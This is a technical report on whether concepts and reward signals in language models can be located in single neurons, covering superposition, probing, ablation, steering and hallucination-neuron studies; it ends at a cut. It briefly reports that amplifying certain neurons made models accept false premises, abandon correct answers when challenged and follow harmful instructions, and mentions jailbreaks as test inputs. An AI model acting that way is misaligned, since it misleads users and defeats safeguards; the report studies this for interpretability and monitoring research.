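# Limits of Locating Concepts and Reward Signals in the Neurons of Language Models

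## Neurons, concepts and rewards in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody designs the steps the finished model takes from question to answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out those steps by examining the model's internals. The aims of the field listed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms.

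A concept or signal in a language model would be easier to watch or modify if it sat in one place. Localisation is the claim that an identifiable small part of the network carries a given concept or signal. In a prominent recent case, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) reported in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that less than 1% of the numbers in a model's hidden state are enough to predict how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. They called the units they found a "reward subsystem". The significance of such a claim depends on the definitions of "neuron" and "reward", which differ from paper to paper.

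### One token through one layer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". The model first looks up a vector for that token, a list of numbers whose length is the same throughout the network. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position. The stream is a running sum: every layer reads from it and adds to it. A typical layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, works in this order:

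1. It makes a normalised copy of the residual stream. The common method, RMSNorm, divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries.
2. Attention reads the normalised copy, along with the copies at earlier positions, and adds its output to the stream. Information moves between positions only here, so this is how something about "France" can reach "is".
3. The layer normalises the updated stream.
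4. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) reads that second copy, position by position, and adds its own output.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

Because of normalisation, when researchers switch off some entries in the stream, the normalised values of the others change too. Suppose the stream is (9, 1, 1, 1). Its root mean square is about 4.6, so the next block receives each 1 as roughly 0.22. If the 9 is set to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and the block receives each 1 as 1.15, about five times as large as before.

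The MLP is where neurons, in the strict sense, are found. Its output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_N w_N

Here wₙ is the output vector of neuron n, which is set during training and is the same for every input. The activation aₙ is a single number that changes from token to token. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of its own vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it as a "context-gated steering vector".

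In the original transformer design the activation was max(0, uₙ·x), where x is the normalised stream and uₙ is a vector of input weights. The dot product uₙ·x multiplies matching entries and adds them up, so it measures how far x points along uₙ. Such a neuron is either off or positive. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a gated form called SwiGLU, which gives each neuron two sets of input weights:

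aₙ = Swish(gₙ·x) × (uₙ·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish(z) is near zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive, so the first factor acts as a gate on the second. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

The second factor can have either sign, and so can the activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) conclude in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that one neuron may add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. If the gate input is 3 and the other input is −2, the activation is about −5.7. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper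 and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector, and a search for high positive activations would miss this.

### Four things that papers call a location

**An MLP neuron** is one term of the sum above. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "neuron" only for this unit, and so does this report. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all.

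**A residual-stream coordinate** is one entry of the running vector, such as the 9 in the example of normalisation. Xu and colleagues call this a neuron too, and their "under 1%" is a share of these coordinates. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own readings, whereas a coordinate holds a running total to which every neuron and attention head in every earlier layer may have added.

The architecture also gives the residual stream's coordinates no special standing. In a model with RMSNorm, an engineer could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. This doesn't work for neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which is why researchers call them a "privileged basis." In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest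 set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they described the MLPs by neuron activations than when they used the coordinates of the MLPs' output. Training may still give particular coordinates unusual roles, but that has to be shown case by case.

**A direction** is a weighted combination of coordinates that researchers treat as one quantity. Many concepts do seem to behave this way, an observation known as the linear representation hypothesis: the direction stands for the concept, and the distance along it stands for the concept's strength. Take a stream of four coordinates and suppose that the concept "French" is the direction

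d = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

With the stream at (1, 1, 1, 1), the reading along d is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a layer adds four units of "French", the stream becomes (3, 3, −1, 3) and the reading rises to 5. Although the concept is one number, adding it moved every coordinate by 2, up or down, so "French" is not located in any single coordinate.

Let a second concept, "plural", have the direction e = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It is perpendicular to d, so adding "plural" does not change the reading for "French". Adding four units of "plural" to the original stream gives (3, −1, 3, 3). The first coordinate rises from 1 to 3, as it did when "French" was added. Someone who watched only that coordinate would correctly find that it responds to "French", but could easily make the mistake of concluding that it is a "French" unit.

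**An SAE feature** comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train on recorded activations of the first. The autoencoder has to rewrite each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary and the fᵢ say how active each one is. A penalty in training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so that a handful of features has to account for any given x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such dictionaries on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one humanly recognisable thing. But the features are the autoencoder's account of the model, and the account is approximate: Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers put the output of a 16-million-feature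 dictionary in place of GPT-4's own activations, and GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many neurons looked hard to interpret. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One such neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A four-dimensional space has room for only four mutually perpendicular directions, so a fifth must overlap with at least one of them. This overlap slightly disturbs their readings, but does little harm if the features are rarely active together.

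A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both. Researchers disagree about how much superposition real models contain. For instance, Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons.

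### Reading, removing and adding

Researchers have three basic ways to connect any of these units to a concept.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from the network's activations. The researcher runs many texts through the network, records the activations, labels each text (as French or not, for example) and fits the probe to the labels. The simplest probe learns a single direction like d above. Xu and colleagues instead use a small two-layer network, which can also combine coordinates nonlinearly. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the rest of the network may not use it, so Sharkey and colleagues class what probes find as correlations.

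Ablation tests whether the network uses a unit. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the network and measures how the output changes.

Steering changes a model's output by adding to an activation or scaling it up. The *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when the output vector of each of its neurons is added, one at a time, to the residual stream. With the vector for neuron 271 of layer 7 added, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of 884,736 trials, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. The added vector was at first 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream at that point, and it was shortened only where the reply was incoherent. Results like this show what a vector can do to a model at high strength, but they are weak evidence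 about what the neuron does in ordinary use, when its activation may be small.

Reports of such experiments often call a set of units *necessary* or *sufficient* for a behaviour. The set is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Both properties come in degrees, which Arora and colleagues measure on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance with every unit ablated. Suppose the model's margin in favour of the correct verb form is 4 points when it is intact and 0 when every unit is ablated. If the margin is 3.6 when only the chosen neurons run normally, their "faithfulness", a measure of sufficiency, is 0.9. If the margin is 0.4 when only the chosen neurons are ablated, their "completeness", a measure of necessity, is 0.1. A low completeness score is better, because it means that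 little of the behaviour survives without those neurons.

Showing that a neuron is necessary for a behavior does not show what information it carries. A radio cannot play music without its power supply, but the power supply does not carry the tune. Sufficiency can also be meant in a weak sense. When Xu and colleagues write that under 1% of neurons suffice to predict state value, they mean that a probe needs only those neurons to make the prediction. This does not show that the model itself could work with only those neurons.

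### Three senses of "value" and "reward"

In everyday speech and much writing on AI safety, values are things people care about, such as honesty or fairness. A model may represent these as concepts, just as it may represent "French".

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a score that a model's answer receives during training. The model produces an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics problems, the score is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score comes from outside the network after the answer is complete, and there is normally no score when someone uses the finished model.

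The third sense is the expectation of success, which is the one Xu and colleagues study. The state, s, is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The state value, V(s), is the average final reward if the same model continues from s. With rewards of 0 and 1, this is the probability of a correct answer. A researcher can estimate it by having the model finish the response many times from s and counting the correct endings. Four correct endings out of ten give an estimate of 0.4. This procedure doesn't require examining the network's activations, and V(s) is well defined for any system that writes text and receives a grade, even if no part of the system encodes it. Saying that a model *has* value neurons also requires that something in its activations tracks V(s).

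The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the change in state value from one step to the next:

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

At the last step, the actual reward replaces γV(sₜ). A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and δ is plain subtraction.

Suppose a model is working on an algebra problem that it solves 40% of the time. It finds a useful substitution, which raises its chance of success to 80%. Then it drops a minus sign, and the chance falls to 30%. Its final answer is wrong, so it receives a reward of 0.

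| Step | Value before | Value or reward after | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the substitution | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Drops the minus sign | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gives the wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 (reward) | −0.3 |

With no discounting, the errors always add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, here −0.4, because the values in between cancel. The total depends only on how hard the problem was for the model and whether it got the answer right, while the individual errors show where in the response its chances rose or fell. If the model's chances had stayed at 40% until it gave the same wrong answer, the errors would have been 0, 0 and −0.4, which add up to the same total.

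## Whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit

An expected reward is a single number, and so is a neuron's activation at a given token. It would be convenient if one neuron could represent the expected reward, or if one neuron represented a concept such as "French". Early studies of image networks made this look plausible, because many of the neurons examined matched recognisable concepts. In the early 2020s most of the field decided that neurons were the wrong unit and began using others. In the autumn of 2026 several research groups argued that this was a mistake, or at least an overreaction.

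The argument that a single neuron is a meaningful unit mixes three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that neurons are readable, meaning a short description captures what each one does. The second is that they are sparse, meaning only a small share of them matters on any one token. The third and strongest is that a concept is located in a single neuron. For example, a model could have readable neurons and still need 100,000 of them for every token.

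### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known case of a neuron responding to unrelated things is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit from the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car signal in neurons used for something else, so that later layers could recover it. Other image networks had similar neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one neuron in the classifier ResNet50 that was highly active for lipstick and wild boars, and another that fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

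Superposition may explain why training produces such mixtures. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained very small networks to compress many features into few neurons and then recover them, including one network with 400 features and 30 neurons. When features rarely occurred together, the networks gave them overlapping directions.

An example with two neurons and five features shows how this works. The two activations define a point on a plane, and the five features have directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are cos 72°, or about 0.31, and those for the other two are about −0.81. A network that subtracts 0.31 from every reading and keeps only the positive results is left with feature 1 alone.

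When features 1 and 3 are active together, their own readings fall to 0.19 because each partly cancels the other. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. After the subtraction, only feature 2 is left, although it was never active. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of this research, has a similar example in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple". The arrangement is useful if such coincidences are rare enough. Each of the two neurons responds to nearly all the features, but only because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

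Attempts to describe the neurons of language models also went badly. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project used language models to write descriptions of another model's neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Some later used transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features.

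GPT-4 lost much of its performance when a dictionary's output replaced its activations, which was typical of these tools. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually reduced performance at least as much. Neurons do not have this problem because they are parts of the model itself. Superposition is still the usual explanation for why they appear disordered, including in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

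### The classic examples, looked at again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew both InceptionV1 examples. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the researchers' tools misled them.

The main tool was feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. *推翻一切！* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, explains that InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm could raise activations by adding whiskers and fur, and people who looked at the result mistook the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what lowered the neuron's activation. Their results suggest that 4e:55 detects V shapes, such as a fox's face, a flame, the spray from a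 fireboat or the pointed front of a car. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. The "dog" neurons turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, which include many photographed cars as well as dogs. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, although the superposition account required one to.

Two experiments on the same network support this reading. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons at 99–100% after later improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged. 高 reports that in the second experiment, the team cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were broader but still readable, although they should have been hard to interpret if a shortage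 of neurons makes networks pack unrelated things together. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

A theoretical paper, *Complete or Sparse* (2026), predicts instead that the best code is distributed when a network has too few neurons. With enough neurons, the best code aligns individual neurons with the underlying variables, provided that those variables are distinct and rarely occur together, and that activations cannot be negative. This may be compatible with the InceptionV1 results, because the theory concerns codes that preserve the underlying variables, while an image classifier can stop distinguishing curves at different angles and still name the object. A language model has to predict exact words and probably has less freedom to drop detail, so the InceptionV1 experiments are only modest evidence about language models.

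Linsefors doubts superposition among MLP neurons for other reasons. Linsefors argues that packing features into the neurons as well as the residual stream would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons.

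### What a description of a neuron covers

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Because a gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, the audits treat each sign of its activation as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

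The difficulty is deciding what counts as one function. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic grew by "recursive generalization", with each new use branching off an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The history makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. With enough intermediate steps, almost any two things can be related. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

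Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, put less weight on whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. For a given firing of a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They then clustered these small circuits and called each cluster a "mode" of the neuron. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare tornado mode. They say that some neurons are polysemantic.

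The researchers also tested whether descriptions of neurons allow predictions. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers gave to a judge model. The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activations token by token where it fires strongly. Simulations based on the descriptions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that a perfect simulation would undo. For example, if ablation raised the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and a perfect simulation would undo all of that increase, these simulations would bring the loss back to about 2.03. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

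A capable model may find a theme in the texts that most activate almost any direction, so good descriptions alone do not show that neurons are special. To show that, neurons must be cleaner than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which is why Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines.

Transcoders provide a separate check because training can give their features any direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders and found that many features were copies of single neurons, with almost the same reading and writing directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more. This is good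 evidence that neurons in late layers are not arbitrary axes. In early layers, the neuron copies' share of activations was close to zero in the models where the researchers measured it layer by layer.

In the same study, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but did noticeably worse when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled from the full range of activations. This matches the finding by Tigges and colleagues that neurons have most of their effect in the top and bottom 3% of their range, which is also where descriptions work best. A description can therefore be accurate for the activations with the most effect but describe the many weaker ones poorly.

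A neuron's score also depends on the model that describes it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model trained so that only a few neurons can be active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. The specially trained model scored 0.866, 43% better than an ordinary model with the same loss. The ordinary model therefore scored about 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. That is far below 95%, but the networks, the describing models and the tests all differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

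Some critics question the researchers' choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants the Goodfire methods tested on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, system prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The post contains no measurements, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The choice also matters because safety researchers care most about behaviour in unusual situations.

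### Reading what a neuron writes

Most of these descriptions start from the texts that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also ask what the neuron then adds to the residual stream, which can differ a great deal from what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions that neurons read with the directions they write in 12 models. The two tended to align in the early and middle layers, so that neurons strengthened what they detected, but tended to be opposite in the last layers. Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), likewise found neurons that detect a particular token and then remove information about it from the stream. A label based on the texts that most activate such a neuron would describe the information it removes.

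Shone and Dunlap read an output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions into one matrix per layer, which translates a vector in the middle of the network into the words the vector makes more likely. The average is rough because some positions contribute very noisy values, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the groups of activations that give poor readings.

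The "John" neuron promotes the name "John", for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, by subtracting its output vector when its activation is negative. Its activation can also be positive, but only when its gate is nearly shut. For example, with a gate input of −1 and a second input of −2, Swish gives −0.27, and the product is +0.54. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so these positive activations stay small unless the second input is very negative. A search for high positive activations therefore misses the neuron's main effect. The automated description that Shone and Dunlap quote for this neuron doesn't mention John.

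The "John" neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, because it responds to both password crackers and evangelists, but its output is the same in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is narrow, because a neuron can contribute a single concept, as the "John" neuron does, without its activity indicating whether the model is dealing with software or scripture.

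Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier research had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make a neuron in layer 10 hard to compare with one in layer 20. If the meaning is nearly fixed, researchers can search the whole model for neurons whose outputs represent a given concept. A companion post applies this to safety work.

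### How many neurons a token needs

The evidence for sparsity comes from switching neurons off. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the actual next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, this would lower the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

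The 320 neurons are chosen separately for each token and layer, so this does not mean the model could do without the others altogether.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models, which fits Voita and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models are sparser. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

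| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Both trends are real, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that larger models divide their work more finely. But a full account of why Gemma 3 produced a particular word would have to cover 286,000 neurons, which is a very large number even if each one is clear.

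inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the Goodfire test. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the Goodfire rule. Ranking all of them together brings the figure down to 12%, which is still more than 7.8%.

In mixture-of-experts models, neurons can look selective, and therefore more readable, because the router sends each expert only certain kinds of token. The group sorted the same tokens in two such models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group had not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The study also did not test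 Cammarata's 90% figure, for which the group announced a separate labelling study.

### Whether a concept sits in one neuron

None of the 2026 work claims that each concept has its own neuron, and some of it is evidence against this. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can interpret them individually even though no single neuron represents the whole fact. The "John" neuron can supply a name, but other parts of the network have to establish that the question is about a Gospel. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits of neurons rather than single neurons.

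In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the next token by multiplying each neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in it. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then split the resulting network into communities. They tested each community on new prompts by removing it and, separately, by keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers.

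One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with KL divergence, which is zero when the next-token probabilities do not change. They counted values above 0.7 as substantial damage and values below 0.2 as good preservation. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. When they kept the six, plus four neurons that are active on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053. The other 26 layers ran as usual, so the test shows that the six are sufficient only within their own layers.

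This is about as local as a behaviour in a language model has been shown to be, yet no single neuron is responsible for it. The six neurons are mostly redundant. Removing any one does almost no damage, so an experimenter who ablated them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none mattered. The communities found so far also leave most behaviour unexplained. They explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contribution of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Some of the remaining behaviour may depend on communities that the search missed, and some may come from computation that no small group of neurons carries out.

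A neuron can also appear to represent a concept when it does not. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for neurons that detect 1,500 bigrams, or particular pairs of words. The best neuron for each pair scored very well on the usual measure, with an average AUC of 0.988. Yet almost none of the texts that activated these neurons most strongly contained the pair, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A neuron that responds to place names in general, for example, would get a high score for "New York" because it ranks texts containing that pair far above random text, even though it is not specific to New York.

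## How neurons linked to a concept are selected

The usual way to find neurons linked to a concept is to score every neuron in the model on a set of labelled texts and keep those with the highest scores. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's work, the best neuron for a word pair had an excellent score but was usually not specific to that pair. Which neurons are selected depends on what the score measures. A neuron may fire strongly on French text, help a probe tell French from other text, or change which French words the model writes, and it can do any one of these without the others.

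### Comparing average activations

The simplest score is a difference in means:

scoreₙ = (mean of aₙ on texts with the concept) − (mean of aₙ on texts without it)

This score takes little compute, because researchers only have to record activations. But a neuron whose activations vary widely can show a large difference by chance, and a neuron with a short output vector adds little to the residual stream even when it is highly active. Dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation corrects for the variation but not for the short output vector.

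With more than two groups of texts, the choice of comparison matters too. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to questions about particular cultures, in models that take images as well as text. For each neuron and each of 25 cultures, they computed the firing rate, which is the share of tokens on which the neuron's gate is positive. Using only the gate meant they could also find neurons that work by subtraction, like the "John" neuron. One standard score is the distance between a neuron's firing rate for one culture and its average rate over all cultures.

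Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of tokens in questions about India, 58% in questions about Indonesia, and 2% for each of three other cultures. Its rate for India is 35 points above its average of about 25%, so it would rank high as an "India" neuron, although it is nearly as active for Indonesia. Zhao and colleagues proposed using the gap between the top culture and the runner-up, which is only 2 points here. When they disabled the selected neurons, this gap proved better at identifying culture-specific neurons than scores based only on the firing rate or on how evenly a neuron fires across cultures. Its weakness is that a neuron that fires equally often for two cultures scores zero for both.

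### Training a sparse probe

Instead of scoring neurons separately, researchers can train one probe on all of them and keep those with the largest weights. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used this method to find neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They had a model answer each of many trivia questions ten times. They then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each answer, they measured how large each neuron's output was compared with the whole MLP output:

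contributionₙ = |aₙwₙ| / |MLP output|

The bars denote vector length. Because the formula includes the output vector wₙ, it no longer overstates the contribution of a neuron whose output vector is short. But lengths have no sign, so the measure cannot distinguish a neuron that adds its vector from one that subtracts it. For example, if two neurons write +3 and −2 along the same direction and no others are active, the MLP output has length 1, and their contributions are 3 and 2.

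The probe multiplies each neuron's contribution by a weight θₙ, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is a hallucination. Training minimises

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_N|)

The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons". Some neurons are active whenever a model states a fact, true or false, and others are active on filler such as "The answer is". To exclude both kinds, Gao and colleagues included correct answers and filler words among the examples the probe had to classify as not hallucinated.

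In all six models, the lists contained fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons. In Mistral-7B, the probe classified 78.4% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, which the probe was not trained on, the figures were 75.5% and 59.4%. The H-neuron probes were more accurate than the random-neuron probes in 23 of the 24 comparisons across models and datasets. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where the H-neuron probe scored 43.1% and the random-neuron probe 50.6%. Probes on random neurons often did better than guessing, which suggests that many neurons carry some information about errors.

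Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They concluded that the neurons promote compliance in general and that hallucination is one result. They had chosen λ partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the candidate neurons suppressed, so good trivia performance under suppression is not independent evidence that the final set is safe to remove.

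The L1 penalty does not reliably choose among neurons that carry the same information. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the same predictions and the same penalty. If one neuron happens to be slightly less noisy in the training data, the probe may give it all the weight and drop the other. A penalty on squared weights, called L2, would be 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it favours splitting the weight between the two neurons. Under L1, a weight of zero means only that the neuron added little to the neurons already selected.

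Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this had happened with H-neurons. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, and in a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again: nine neurons in Gemma were enough for an AUC of 0.81 on trivia questions. But the particular neurons were not special:

- Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with some neuron that was not selected.
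- When the researchers resampled the trivia data and searched again, the lists overlapped about as much as two lists of ten that share six neurons.
- With an L2 penalty instead of L1, only one of ten trivia neurons was still in the top ten.
- Separate searches on web questions and biomedical questions had no neuron in common, yet a probe trained on the web questions reached an AUC of 0.81 on the biomedical ones.

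The last result is the most informative because it means different small sets of neurons can carry much the same signal. H-neurons are therefore good evidence that a few neurons are enough to detect many hallucinations, but poor evidence that hallucination is located in those neurons. The same concern applies whenever researchers select units by probe weight, as Xu and colleagues did for reward.

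Cavus and colleagues also found that suppressing the "hallucination neurons" had a small effect. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they suppressed random neurons in the same layers. The model may have done worse because it refused more often, since the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

### Following the gradient

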